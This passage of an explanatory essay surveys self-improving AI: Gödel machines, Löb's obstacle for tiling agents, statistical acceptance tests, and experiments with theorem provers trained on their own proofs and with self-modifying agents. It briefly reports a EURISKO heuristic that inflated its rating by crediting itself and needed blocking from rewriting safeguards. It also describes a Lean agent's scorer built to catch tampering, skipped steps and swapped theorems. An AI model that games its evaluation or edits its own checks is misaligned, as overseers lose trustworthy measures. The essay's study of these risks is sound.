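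The constant can still be enormous. With 10 possible instructions and a technique 20 instructions long, it is 10²⁰. If the technique needs a million steps, the search takes about 10²⁶ steps, or roughly three million years at a trillion steps per second. In principle the machine could prove that a faster searcher is useful and switch to it, but it has to find that proof with the slow searcher. Schmidhuber ends by asking which theorems a designer should supply at the start so that the machine need not prove them.

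### Useful rewrites that the machine cannot prove useful

Rice's theorem rules out a general test of whether a successor is better. To see why, suppose such a test existed. Take any program Q and build a successor that first runs Q and then, if Q ever finishes, behaves like a known improvement. This successor is better exactly when Q finishes, so we could use the test to determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do that.

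This doesn't prevent proofs in particular cases. A programmer can prove that binary search finds a name in a sorted list of a million with about 20 comparisons, whereas reading from the top may take a million. A Gödel machine needs only cases like this one, where a proof exists. Schmidhuber adds that Rice's theorem concerns behavior on infinitely many inputs, while a real machine processes a limited number of events in its lifetime.

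Gödel's incompleteness theorems imply that any consistent set of axioms that a program can list, and that includes enough arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable, including the axioms' own consistency. Some of these statements will be about useful rewrites. For example, a machine might run forever in an environment that offers a huge prize for finding a contradiction in the machine's axioms, and spend 1 percent of its time looking for one. If the axioms are consistent, abandoning the search would only help. But a proof that abandoning it is useful would also prove the axioms consistent, so the machine cannot find such a proof and keeps looking.

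Schmidhuber answers that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, people cannot do much either. This is unconvincing, because people adopt most improvements without proof. Engineers test a new network design by training it and measuring the result. Schmidhuber's own earlier systems also relied on measurement, undoing any self-modification that was not followed by faster growth in reward.

For present AI systems, incompleteness is a much less pressing problem than the difficulty of writing the axioms. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that formal proof is compatible with an uncertain world, since the axioms can include probabilities. They see the practical difficulty as getting an adequate model and proof for changes to a complex learning system. For example, nobody has axioms that can be used to prove that a certain choice of training data will produce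 a better AI researcher.

### Why an agent cannot simply trust its own proofs

A harder logical problem arises when the rewritten machine will keep acting on its own proofs. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a draft by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, addresses this problem. According to *New Research Page and Two New Articles* (2013), an announcement by the AI safety research institute MIRI, the draft models self-modification with agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

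Suppose agent A₀ reasons in a theory T, a fixed set of axioms and inference rules, and takes an action only if T proves the action safe. A₀ is deciding whether to build a successor, A₁, that will follow the same rule in situations A₀ cannot foresee. Let □φ mean "T proves φ". A₀ can prove that whenever A₁ takes an action b, □(b is safe) holds. But before building A₁, A₀ must conclude that b is in fact safe, so it needs T to prove □φ → φ for every statement φ of the form "b is safe".

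By Löb's theorem, T proves □φ → φ only when T already proves φ. The theorem follows in a few lines from Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ.
2. Let T* be T with "not φ" as an extra axiom. T* proves "not φ", so it also proves "not □φ", which means that T does not prove φ.
3. T proves φ exactly when adding "not φ" to T produces a contradiction. "T does not prove φ" therefore amounts to "T* is consistent".
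4. So T* proves its own consistency. By Gödel's result, T* must be inconsistent.
5. Adding "not φ" to T therefore produces a contradiction, which means that T proves φ.

If T allowed the step from □φ to φ for every action, it would prove that every action is safe, including harmful ones. A₀ can still prove particular actions safe one at a time, but then it has to do the reasoning it would otherwise delegate.

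The Gödel machine faces the same difficulty. Schmidhuber showed that a proof of a target theorem covers all later rewrites. But if the new code will keep making rewrites based on proofs, the machine will generally have to prove that such proofs lead to good rewrites, and Löb's theorem blocks this step. The machine avoids the problem when it can work out everything the new code will ever do, for example if the new code just repeats one simple action forever.

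One repair is to give each generation a weaker theory than its parent. Let T₁ be T plus the axiom that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent reasoning in T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉₉. After a hundred generations, the agents reason in T itself and can approve no more successors.

An agent with an endless sequence of theories won't run out of them, but it can fail in another way. Suppose the agent has to press a button at some point, no matter when. It proves that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, so it leaves the job to the successor. Each successor reasons the same way, and no agent ever presses the button.

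Benja Fallenstein proposed a single theory containing a symbol κ that stands for an unspecified number. When a successor proves a statement about κ, its parent may accept the same statement about κ − 1. Trust still goes down by one step per generation, but parent and successor use the same theory. MIRI says later work by Fallenstein and Nate Soares demonstrates that certain proof-based agents can tile.

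Other researchers have dropped the requirement of proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't obstruct agents that reason in probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their properties. The paper sketches basic preservation results for agents that maximize expected utility. This approach seems to fit real AI systems better, since they don't act on proofs, but the results are about idealized decision-makers, which are very different from trained networks.

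### A new prover needs no trust, but a new checker does

These obstacles don't affect a system that only improves its prover. The same kernel checks every proof, however much the prover's code changes, so the system never has to prove □φ → φ, and Löb's theorem doesn't limit how many times it can replace its prover.

If a theorem prover replaces its proof checker, no other program checks the theorems that the new one accepts. If it accepts one false theorem, later proofs can cite that theorem and use the resulting contradiction to derive any statement. A successor that acts freely poses a similar problem. An AI that does research takes thousands of actions as it chooses experiments, spends money and edits training code, and no proof checker can test whether those actions serve its developers' goals.

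Loop 1, in which a prover trains on its own proofs, therefore avoids the trust problem. So does loop 3, in which a system rewrites its prover's code, as long as the checker stays fixed. Loop 4, in which a system designs its successors, still faces the problem. But Löb's theorem doesn't prevent loop 4 from running, since developers already release AI models without proving anything of the sort about them. The theorem makes it harder to be certain that successors will keep their predecessors' goals, which matters more for whether an intelligence explosion would be safe than for whether one would happen.

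A fixed checker has a cost of its own. If it accepts only very small steps, proofs become extremely long. Milawa, which Jared Davis built for his dissertation, *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (2009), shows how a system can move to a more powerful checker without taking it on trust. Milawa starts with a simple checker that accepts only the most primitive steps of its logic. A more powerful checker might accept a whole calculation as one step. Before Milawa will switch, the user must give the current checker a proof of this statement:

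the new checker accepts φ → □φ

Whenever the new checker accepts φ, a proof of φ in the original primitive steps exists, even if nobody writes it out. After the switch, the new checker can help verify the next one. Davis worked up through eleven levels this way, ending with a checker that accepts proofs by induction and other high-level methods.

Löb's theorem doesn't block this because □φ is the conclusion of the implication, not its premise. Milawa proves that the new checker is as reliable as the original logic, but not that the original logic is reliable. Magnus Myreen and Davis later proved that Milawa accepts only true statements in *The Reflective Milawa Theorem Prover Is Sound* (2014), using HOL4, a separate proof assistant with a stronger logic. Their proof extends down to the machine code that runs Milawa.

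Milawa is good evidence that a system can replace its own checker many times without losing reliability. It is weaker evidence about self-improvement, because the top checker can establish only theorems that the bottom one could have established in principle, and because Davis designed the levels himself.

### Allowing a small chance of error

Proof is too strict a standard for most changes to an AI system. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead keeps self-written code that does well on a benchmark, and so loses the guarantee that a proof would give. Wu and colleagues try to keep part of that guarantee with their Statistical Gödel Machine, which replaces the proof with a statistical test and limits the chance that it will ever accept a change that is not an improvement.

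The system picks a candidate by any method, freezes it, and compares it with the current version on fresh examples. Before the k-th comparison, it sets αₖ, the largest allowed chance of accepting a candidate that is no better. The αₖ may not add up to more than δ, the error budget. The chance of at least one wrong acceptance can't exceed the sum of the αₖ, so it never exceeds δ, however long the system runs.

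One schedule that works is αₖ = δ/(k(k + 1)). With a budget of 5 percent, the first test gets 2.5 percent, the second 0.83 percent, the third 0.42 percent and the tenth about 0.045 percent. The first ten tests, including failed ones, use about 4.5 percentage points of the budget, and no number of further tests can use up the rest. If a system instead allowed 5 percent on every test, it could have up to an 87 percent chance of accepting at least one of 40 useless candidates in independent tests.

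The stricter tests need more evidence. Wu and colleagues give a formula for how many examples are enough for a simple test. Suppose a candidate raises the success rate by two percentage points, and the system should have a 90 percent chance of accepting it. By their formula, about 59,000 examples are enough on the first test, 92,000 on the tenth and 126,000 on the hundredth, though sharper tests may need fewer. If the gain is only one percentage point, each of these numbers quadruples. Shrinking gains are therefore a much bigger problem for this method than a long run of tests.

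In one experiment, a system repeatedly adjusted a standard method of numerical integration. When it accepted changes based on eight sampled problems, 76.5 percent of 2,000 runs included at least one accepted change that was not an improvement. Another experiment ran the full procedure on an image classifier, but for only two attempts. The system accepted the first change and rejected the second. This shows that the procedure can be carried out, but doesn't show that it can support a long series of improvements.

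The guarantee has three gaps. First, a system that rejects every proposed change satisfies it, so it doesn't ensure progress. Second, it covers only the chosen measure of success, such as accuracy on a set of images. Third, testing one trained model doesn't certify the procedure that trained it, so evidence that a successor is better at its task is not evidence that it would be better at producing another successor. The design also depends on preventing the system from editing the evaluator, the test data and the record of the error budget, much as the kernel is protected in a proof assistant.

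### Improvements that undermine learning

A change that is proven to be an improvement can still do harm if the proof is about the wrong quantity. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies an agent that changes itself only when it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility, as measured on its limited data.

One example is a learner that sorts points on a line into two classes using the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree d can separate any d + 1 points in every possible way. Suppose the learner raises the degree whenever this improves its fit to the data. With 50 training points whose classes were decided by coin tosses, it will fit all of them perfectly by degree 49. Although each increase in degree improved its fit to those points, it will predict the next toss no better than chance.

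The largest number of points that a family of predictors can separate in every way is called its VC dimension, a measure of the family's capacity. Wang and colleagues consider all the predictors that an agent could reach through its self-modifications. They prove that the agent keeps a general guarantee of learning exactly when this whole collection has a finite VC dimension. The guarantee is that, with enough examples from any source, the agent will probably do almost as well as the best predictor available to it. (Model collapse, in which training on a model's own output makes later models worse, is a separate problem.)

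A system can lose the guarantee and still learn well, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible source of data. Large neural networks, for example, often predict well even though they have the capacity to memorize their training examples. The theorem also assumes that the examples are independent draws from a fixed source, which isn't true for an AI that does research and chooses its own experiments.

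Wang and colleagues propose two conditions for accepting a change. The new predictor must reduce the error on separate validation data by a set margin, and it must belong to a family whose capacity was capped in advance. With high probability, each accepted change then reduces the true error by at least some amount τ, which limits the number of changes. If the error starts at 30 percent, the best predictor in the family has an error of 10 percent, and τ is one percentage point, the agent can make at most 20 accepted changes. Reducing the error below 10 percent requires a larger family, which needs more data to keep the same guarantee.

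The two conditions protect the agent only if it can't weaken them. If it can edit the rule that approves edits, that rule needs a safeguard too, and so does the safeguard, and so on. Wang and colleagues suggest making the rule unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every new rule to preserve the cap on capacity. They say they have not fully solved this regress.

### What rewriting cannot change

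A system can pass its tests and still be wrong on some inputs, even in very small cases. In an example from *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026), an agent learns a rule from a teacher and must decide when it no longer needs the teacher. The agent is told that the rule uses some of the last three binary digits of a number and outputs 1 if an odd number of those it uses are 1.

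Suppose the true rule uses the last two digits. The agent asks about 3, 5 and 6, which are 011, 101 and 110 in binary, and the teacher answers 0, 1 and 1. A rule that uses only the third digit from the right would also give these answers, but it differs from the true rule on the number 1. The agent could have worked out in advance that asking about 6 was useless, because the first two answers determine the third. If it asks about 1 instead of 6, it can prove its rule correct for every number. This proof is possible because the agent knows what kind of rule to expect. Lu shows that no general procedure can supply the information needed for such a proof when the candidate rules are arbitrary programs, even if there are only two candidates.

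Lu's other main result limits what an agent can compute by rewriting itself. Let A be everything the agent can consult, such as a database or a teacher. The agent may rewrite its problem solver, its tests, and the program that does the rewriting any number of times. As long as a computer with access to A can carry out each rewrite, a single fixed program with access to A can simulate the agent through all of its rewrites. So if the agent learns to answer a question correctly on every input, some fixed program with access to A could already answer it. In particular, the agent can never learn to decide, for every program with access to A, whether that program finishes.

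This is a limit on what is computable, and Lu notes that it puts no ceiling on practical gains. One of the paper's examples is an agent that answers more and more questions quickly by storing their answers, though it never becomes able to compute anything new in principle. An intelligence explosion would only require systems that get faster and more accurate at AI research, and there is no reason to think AI research depends on uncomputable answers.

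## Experiments with provers trained on their own proofs

Researchers have measured how much a prover gains from a round of training on its own proofs and how soon the gains run out, neither of which these theorems predict. The measurements come mostly from loop 1, where a prover trains on the proofs it finds, but some of the experiments also cover parts of loop 2, where a translator supplies the statements.

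Most of the scores come from miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 formal statements drawn mainly from high-school competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. Researchers can tune a system on half of them and keep the other 244 for the final test. A prover solves a problem if the proof checker accepts at least one of its attempts. More attempts give a higher score, so scores are comparable only between provers that had similar numbers of attempts.

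### Two rounds of expert iteration in 2022

Wu and colleagues, who had used language models to translate competition problems, also used such translations to train a prover called Thor. Thor was a language model already trained on 2.49 million proof steps from Isabelle's libraries. It wrote proofs step by step and could pass a goal to Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that runs conventional automatic provers. In the procedure below, M₀ is the original Thor, A is the set of translated statements, and B is the set of human-written proofs.

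1. In round i, the current prover Mᵢ₋₁ searches for a proof of every statement in A.
2. The proof checker accepts some of these proofs, which form the set Sᵢ.
3. The trainers pool the accepted proofs from all rounds so far, remove duplicates, and add the human proofs. The pool is S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sᵢ ∪ B.
4. They train M₀ on the pool for one pass. The result is Mᵢ, which starts the next round.

The translator, OpenAI's Codex, produced 3,363 well-formed statements from 3,908 problems. M₀ proved 782 of them, and M₁, trained on those proofs, proved 1,011. On the miniF2F test, M₀ solved 29.9 percent of the problems (73), M₁ 34.0 percent (83) and M₂ 35.2 percent (86). The loop added 5.3 points to Thor, but the second round added only three problems, which is too few to rule out luck. Wu and colleagues' abstract gives the improvement as 29.6 to 35.2 percent, but 29.6 was the previous record, from *Formal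 Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022). That project had also used expert iteration, on problems that people formalized by hand.

Step 4 always returns to M₀ and discards the latest prover. Only the pool of proofs accumulates from round to round, and the network and the training method stay the same. The search took 3,200 of the project's 3,920 hours on Google's TPU chips, and training took 240.

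The experiment also showed that inaccurate translations can be useful. A mistranslated statement may still be a true theorem, and its proof is then valid training data.

Codex did not change between rounds, so the experiment completed only half of loop 2. Wu and colleagues did find one way to train a translator, which is to use pairs made by translating formal statements into English. Codex translated 38 formal statements this way, and 29 of the translations were more or less correct, though by a more relaxed standard than for the other direction.

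### Why the plain loop stalls

After a few rounds, expert iteration runs short of unproved statements within the prover's reach. In one example from *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025), a prover that had solved about 11.4 percent of a training set made 2.5 million attempts at the unproved statements, of which 131 were correct, or about one in 19,000.

The same thing happened on a larger scale in *InternLM2.5-StepProver* (2024), which used more than 20,000 CPU-days on a collection of translated problems and proved or disproved 17 percent of them. The paper concludes that solving more would take more computation for search and a better search algorithm. Later systems mostly tried to keep the loop supplied with statements of the right difficulty.

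### More translated problems

AlphaProof, which Hubert and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, trains on a large set of problems machine-translated into Lean. It uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model after each batch of attempts so that rewarded attempts become more likely. The reward depends on the checker accepting a proof. AlphaProof can also keep training during a test by generating variants of a hard problem, learning to prove those, and returning to the original.

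*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together earned 28 of 42 points at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. AlphaGeometry 2 attempted the geometry problems and AlphaProof the rest. Experts had translated the problems beforehand, so the result is evidence about proving, not translation.

Training at test time applies loop 1 to a single problem. It can raise a prover's score considerably, but practicing on variants of one problem may not make the prover better at others.

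The first version of *Goedel-Prover* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) had a similar supply of translated problems but used plain expert iteration. Two language models translated about 900,000 informal problems into Lean, and a third discarded translations that seemed unfaithful. Adding existing formal statements brought the set to 1.78 million. An older prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, supplied the first proofs. The researchers then ran eight rounds, retraining the same base model each time and enlarging the problem set along the way.

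With 32 attempts per problem, the older prover solved 50.0 percent of the miniF2F test and the final Goedel-Prover solved 57.6 percent. Goedel-Prover also proved 29,700 problems in Lean Workbook, a large set of translated problems, compared with 15,700 for all earlier provers together.

A round on the full set included 16 attempts at each statement, or about 28 million proofs. Checking them kept 8,000 processors busy for ten hours, which is about ten seconds of processor time per proof.

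### A model that invents its own exercises

The difficulty of translated problems depends on what people happened to write. In Dong and Ma's Self-play Theorem Prover (STP), one model instead invents statements and tries to prove them. As the conjecturer, the model receives a proved theorem and a lemma from its proof, and writes a new, related statement. As the prover, it attempts these conjectures along with the unproved statements in Lean Workbook.

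The prover learns from the accepted proofs, except those of easy statements. The conjecturer learns from a conjecture only if it meets three conditions:

- The prover succeeded in some of its attempts, but in no more than a quarter of them.
- The proof uses the lemma that the conjecturer received.
- The proof is not too short for the length of the statement. The researchers drop the 20 percent of conjectures with the lowest ratio, which removes many that are complicated without being deep.

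Suppose the prover makes 32 attempts at each conjecture. A conjecture that it proves twice is useful. One that it proves 20 times is too easy, and one that it never proves may be false. After some training, the prover may prove the first conjecture 20 times too, so the conjecturer has to generate a harder one, and nobody needs to set the difficulty by hand.

The conjecturer could satisfy these conditions with variations on one topic. To prevent this, Dong and Ma give more weight to conjectures that resemble the unproved statements in the human-made dataset. *LeanConjecturer* (2025), which describes another system for generating conjectures, still lists narrowing to a few topics as a problem with STP, along with unstable training.

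In Lean, STP generated 3.6 million conjectures and about 241 million proof attempts. It proved 28.5 percent of its Lean Workbook statements, whereas the best previous result from expert iteration was 13.2 percent. These were training problems, and the two systems differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the conjectures. In a separate Isabelle experiment that isolates this effect better, Dong and Ma took several checkpoints from one training run and continued each with either STP or ordinary expert iteration. STP gained more for the same number of generated proofs. The prover proved at least 47 percent of the conjectures, so it always had something new to learn from.

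Dong and Ma's STP is the best evidence that a self-training loop can delay the point where improvement stalls. They ran it for more than 50 rounds, and their stated aim is an algorithm that can improve indefinitely without more data. STP needs no new data during the run, but it starts from a model trained on human writing and uses human-written problems to guide its training.

*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) describes an earlier system, Minimo, that learns a prover from scratch through a loop of conjectures and proofs. Minimo began with a randomly initialized model and the axioms of propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory, and it improved at both conjecturing and proving. Dong and Ma note that it ran for only five rounds, in a simplified language with a finite choice of proof steps. Minimo shows that the loop can start without human proofs,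 though only in a restricted setting.

### Graded problems and error messages

*Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) combines the loop with several other techniques, including two ways of generating problems close to the prover's current level. When an attempted proof fails, Lean can extract the goals left open, and these become smaller problems. A language model also writes easier versions of unsolved problems and harder versions of solved ones. If a new statement may be false, the training set also includes its negation, so the prover can learn from proving either one.

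The prover also learned to revise its proofs using Lean's error messages, which show where and why a proof failed. With 32 attempts per problem, two rounds of revision raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score on miniF2F from 88.1 to 90.4 percent. On PutnamBench, a set of 644 university competition problems, revision raised the number solved from 43 to 57. The gain on miniF2F shrank when the researchers withheld the error messages, so part of it came from the messages and not just from extra tries.

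By August 2025, the same model had reached 92.6 percent on miniF2F with revision and 1,024 attempts, leaving about 18 of the 244 test problems unsolved. On PutnamBench, it solved 86 problems with 184 attempts each. Another system, Seed-Prover, had solved 331 with an undisclosed and probably much larger budget.

Lin and colleagues also found that late in training, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt kept rising while the chance of solving it within 32 attempts fell. Suppose, for example, that more training changes a prover's success rate per attempt from 50 to 95 percent on problem A and from 5 to 0.5 percent on problem B. Its average success rate per attempt rises from 27.5 to about 48 percent, but its chance of solving B within 32 attempts falls from 81 to 15 percent. The prover becomes more reliable on familiar problems but less likely to find the rare proofs needed for the next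 round of training.

The researchers partly fixed this by averaging the parameters of the trained model with those of the model it started from. The first Goedel-Prover had narrowed in a similar way when its developers added reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised its score from 57.5 to 60.5 percent with 32 attempts, but by only 0.4 points with 3,200 attempts. The model had also begun to overuse `try`, a Lean command that lets a proof continue after a step fails.

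Goedel-Prover-V2 came closer to closing loop 2, because its developers trained the translator by expert iteration too. Lean checked the form of each translation, and a language model checked its meaning. On 300 competition problems, the new translator produced passing translations for 228, compared with 161 for an earlier one. The developers did not use the prover's results to choose which translations to keep, so the system still lacked the feedback between translation and proof that Szegedy had proposed.

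Better translation mattered because many of the old statements were wrong. When people examined a sample of unsolved problems from existing datasets, such as the first Goedel-Prover's, they found that more than 80 percent were incorrect translations. No prover can prove a false statement, so a loop that seems limited by its prover may be limited by its translator.

### Rewriting proofs and finding programs

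*ImProver 2* (Ahuja, Rowney et al., 2026) applies a similar loop to proofs that are already correct. Its model rewrites a Lean proof to make it shorter, divide it into more independent parts, or name fewer outside theorems. In each round, the model writes several versions, Lean rejects the invalid ones, and a program scores the rest. Training then favors the higher-scoring versions. Each round's data also includes a store of earlier examples to keep the model from narrowing.

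The researchers trained a separate series of models for each of the three goals. They also tested the starting model with and without the scaffold, which supplies relevant definitions, the state of the proof after each step, and a summary in English. This let them measure the scaffold's effect separately from the training's. When the goal was shorter proofs, the scaffold accounted for more than half of the total gain. For the other two goals, it accounted for less than 5 percent.

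Most of the improvement came in the first two or three rounds, and then results got worse. Ahuja and colleagues think the model had already learned the most common and useful rewrites, so later rounds gave it fewer new ones and more noise. This loop can speed up loop 1 only if provers learn better from the rewritten proofs, which Ahuja and colleagues did not test.

Thibault Gauthier and Josef Urban have trained a system on its own programs instead of its own proofs. It searches for programs that generate known integer sequences, trains on the ones that work, and searches again. It has continued to make discoveries over many rounds. Running a program is a weaker test than checking a proof, because a program can match every listed term and still be wrong about the next. For example, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 is followed by 32 if each term is double the last, but by 31 if the nth term is the largest number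 of regions that lines joining n points on a circle can divide it into.

### Gains from round to round

The table gives the scores that can be compared across rounds. In the ImProver 2 rows, the starting point already includes the scaffold, and each score is an average change per proof.

| Experiment | Measure | Start | Later scores | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | miniF2F test, percent solved | 29.9 | 34.0, 35.2 | +4.1, +1.2 |
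| Wu and colleagues | miniF2F validation, percent solved | 28.3 | 36.1, 37.3 | +7.8, +1.2 |
| Lin and colleagues, first Goedel-Prover | miniF2F test, percent solved in 32 attempts | 50.0 | 54.1 (round 6), 57.6 (round 8) | +4.1 over six rounds, +3.5 over two |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Proof steps removed | 0.236 | 0.265, 0.318, 0.330, 0.299 | +0.029, +0.053, +0.012, −0.031 |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Independent parts added | 0.007 | 0.062, 0.134, 0.143, 0.096 | +0.055, +0.072, +0.009, −0.047 |
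| Ahuja and colleagues | Named theorems removed | 0.056 | 0.137, 0.206, 0.165 | +0.081, +0.069, −0.041 |

In the 2022 experiment, the second round gained much less than the first, only 29 percent as much on the test problems. If gains had kept shrinking at that rate, the score would have leveled off just below 36 percent, but two rounds are too few to establish a pattern. In ImProver 2, the second round gained more than the first for two of the three goals, but the gains didn't keep growing. Both projects reused a fixed set of problems, so under Dong and Ma's explanation of the stall, their gains should shrink.

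Goedel-Prover is the only case in the table where later rounds might have gained more than earlier ones, but its figures are hard to interpret. The problem set was growing, so later provers had more to learn from. From round six, the developers also added proofs from Lean's library, mathlib, to the training data. The table uses the round-six prover trained with these proofs, which scored 54.1 percent. A round-six prover trained without them scored 56.6 percent, and the last two rounds gained only one point over that score.

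Percentages are also a poor measure of acceleration. The remaining problems are usually the hardest, so a gain of one point may represent more progress at 90 percent than at 30 percent. But steady gains can hide a slowdown if each round uses more computing power. A better test would record how much computation the prover needs for each new proof at a fixed level of difficulty. The table does not show the sustained growth in gains that an intelligence explosion would need.

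### How much of the progress comes from the loop

The best miniF2F scores rose from 35 percent in 2022 to over 92 percent in 2025, but not all of the increase came from training provers on their own proofs. Jiang and colleagues warn that provers' scores can't be compared directly, because the systems differ in language, library, translation and computing budget. The benchmark also changed. Lin and colleagues tested Goedel-Prover-V2 on a version in which other researchers had corrected some faulty statements.

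Part of the increase comes from making more attempts at each problem and from using larger models. With no further training, the 32-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 88.1 percent of the problems with 32 attempts and 92.2 percent with 8,192. Given 32 attempts, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 75.6 percent with 7 billion parameters and 82.4 percent with 671 billion.

Goedel-Prover-V2 also learned a great deal from other models. Its developers started from Qwen3, a general language model, and took the initial proofs from both sizes of DeepSeek-Prover-V2. The translator's first 50,000 examples came from Claude Sonnet 4. With 32 attempts, the first Goedel-Prover had solved 57.6 percent and the second solved 88.1 percent. But the larger DeepSeek prover, which supplied some of the initial proofs, already solved 82.4 percent. Goedel-Prover-V2 surpassed it by 5.7 points, and the 8-billion-parameter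 version by 2.2 points. These smaller margins are more relevant to self-improvement because they measure how far a system surpassed its teacher, although they also reflect a different base model and a better training method.

STP's starting model, a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, solved 53.3 percent of miniF2F with 3,200 attempts, and its final model solved 65.0 percent with the same number. The first Goedel-Prover, built on a closely related model and trained on many more translated problems, reached 62.7 percent. So invented exercises were about as valuable as a very large supply of human ones, at least at this level. The two projects used different amounts of computing power, so we can't tell from the small difference in scores which method is better.

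Scaffolds can matter more than training. ImProver 2's trained model removed an average of 0.330 steps per proof, the same as GPT-5-mini without a scaffold. Adding the scaffold raised GPT-5-mini's average to 0.632, with no training for the task. A small model can catch up with a larger one by training on its own proofs, then fall behind again when the larger one gets better tools.

### Whether a better prover is a better reasoner

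These experiments can show that a prover gets better at the kind of problem it practices on, which is part of link 1 in the chain from a better prover to an intelligence explosion. Link 3 requires the skill to carry over to other kinds of reasoning, and there is evidence against such transfer even within mathematics.

On ProofNet, a benchmark based on undergraduate textbooks, the first Goedel-Prover solved 15.2 percent of problems after eight rounds of training, compared with 16.0 percent for the older prover that supplied its first proofs. Over the same rounds, the score on miniF2F rose by 7.6 points. Across training rounds and settings, better scores on competition problems tended to go with worse scores on ProofNet. Adding mathlib's proofs to the training data at round six raised the ProofNet score but lowered the miniF2F score. Solving competition problems takes clever combinations of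 familiar facts, while the textbook problems depend more on handling abstract definitions.

Transfer may still be possible. STP's final model solved 23.9 percent of ProofNet with 3,200 attempts, and a larger model or a more varied set of problems might transfer better. But a rising miniF2F score is weak evidence of improvement at programming or designing experiments, since it didn't even predict improvement in undergraduate mathematics.

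As with DeepHOL, people made the design decisions. When Goedel-Prover-V2's outputs became less varied, its developers decided to average model parameters. ImProver 2's developers picked the best round for each goal after seeing results on validation problems. The provers' training data contains no examples of such decisions.

Researchers could test link 3 by giving two copies of a general model equal amounts of further training, one on its own checked proofs and the other on ordinary text and code. They could then have both copies predict which of two proposed training methods will work better, and run both methods to check the predictions.

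## Experiments with systems that rewrite their own code

Training on their own proofs changed the provers' parameters, but people still wrote all the code around them. Giving a program control over its own methods is an old idea. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that used heuristics (rules of thumb for what to try next) and could revise them as it ran.

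### EURISKO

EURISKO grew out of Lenat's earlier program AM, which started from simple ideas about sets and used a fixed stock of heuristics to propose new concepts. AM reached prime numbers and then produced fewer and fewer interesting concepts. Lenat thought that heuristics suited to sets worked poorly for numbers, so the program needed a way to create new ones. In EURISKO he stored heuristics in the same format as the concepts they worked on, so a heuristic for specializing a concept could also specialize another heuristic, or itself.

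EURISKO's best-known success came in Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet within a budget. Its fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organizers had changed the rules. Lenat examined the program's results as it ran and discarded the unpromising ones. He gave himself about 60 percent of the credit for the win and the program 40 percent.

One of EURISKO's heuristics earned a nearly perfect rating by adding its name to the list of contributors whenever another heuristic made a valuable discovery. Heuristics could rewrite almost anything in the program, including any safeguard, so Lenat had to prevent them from changing a small part of the code.

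In *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown traced much of AM's success to its programming language, Lisp. Short Lisp programs resemble mathematical definitions so closely that a small change to one often produces another meaningful concept. Heuristics are longer and less like mathematics, and most small changes to them produce nonsense. Lenat also came to think that such programs lacked the general knowledge to tell a promising change from a pointless one. In 1984 he turned to Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. Language models now have some of the knowledge EURISKO lacked, because they have learned from enough code to propose changes that often work.

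### A Lean agent that edits its own workflow

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment so far to a prover that redesigns itself. The agent is a scaffold around DeepSeek V4 Pro, a language model whose parameters stay fixed. It can rewrite its prompts, its tools and its whole procedure for writing and repairing proofs, as well as the part of itself that does the rewriting. It can't change Lean, the scoring code or the rules for choosing problems.

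The first agent, or seed, is deliberately crude. It writes one proof, has Lean check it once, and stops. Any better procedure that appears later must therefore come from the system's own edits. Each generation runs as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. An agent with score q and n children gets a weight of q/(1 + n), so one that scores 0.3 and has no children is three times as likely to become a parent as one that scores 0.5 and has four.
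2. The parent edits a copy of its own code to produce a child.
3. Quick tests confirm that the child runs at all.
4. The child attempts 76 problems, and Lean decides which ones it has solved.
5. After at most three working children, the best agent becomes the champion, and the system may replace some of the 76 problems.

The agent rewrites code that sits next to the scoring code, so the scorer ignores the agent's own reports of success. It joins the original theorem to the agent's proof and has Lean check the result from scratch. It rejects proofs that use `sorry` or `admit`, the commands that let a Lean proof skip a step. It also rejects proofs that try to declare a new theorem, because the agent could otherwise prove an easier statement instead of the original. The agent's code runs in a separate process on copied files, and the system reverts or rejects any tampering with protected files.

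Several of the evolved agents try the `native_decide` command early. It settles a goal by compiling a program and running it. Such a proof is a weaker guarantee because it depends on Lean's compiler, which is a much larger program than the kernel.

### How the problems got harder

The problems come in three levels: one-step lemmas that the researchers wrote, competition problems from the validation half of miniF2F, and university problems from PutnamBench. Across the whole pool, the seed solved about 52 percent of the first level, 18 percent of the second and almost none of the third. Of the 76 starting problems, 27 came from the first level, 46 from the second and 3 from the third. The seed solved 28 of the 76.

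The system changes the problems only if the champion solves more than 30 percent of them. It then retires up to six problems that every agent in the generation solved. Each replacement comes from the same level as the retired problem, or from the next level up if the champion has solved at least 70 percent of the problems at that level. New problems count as unsolved until an agent has tried them.

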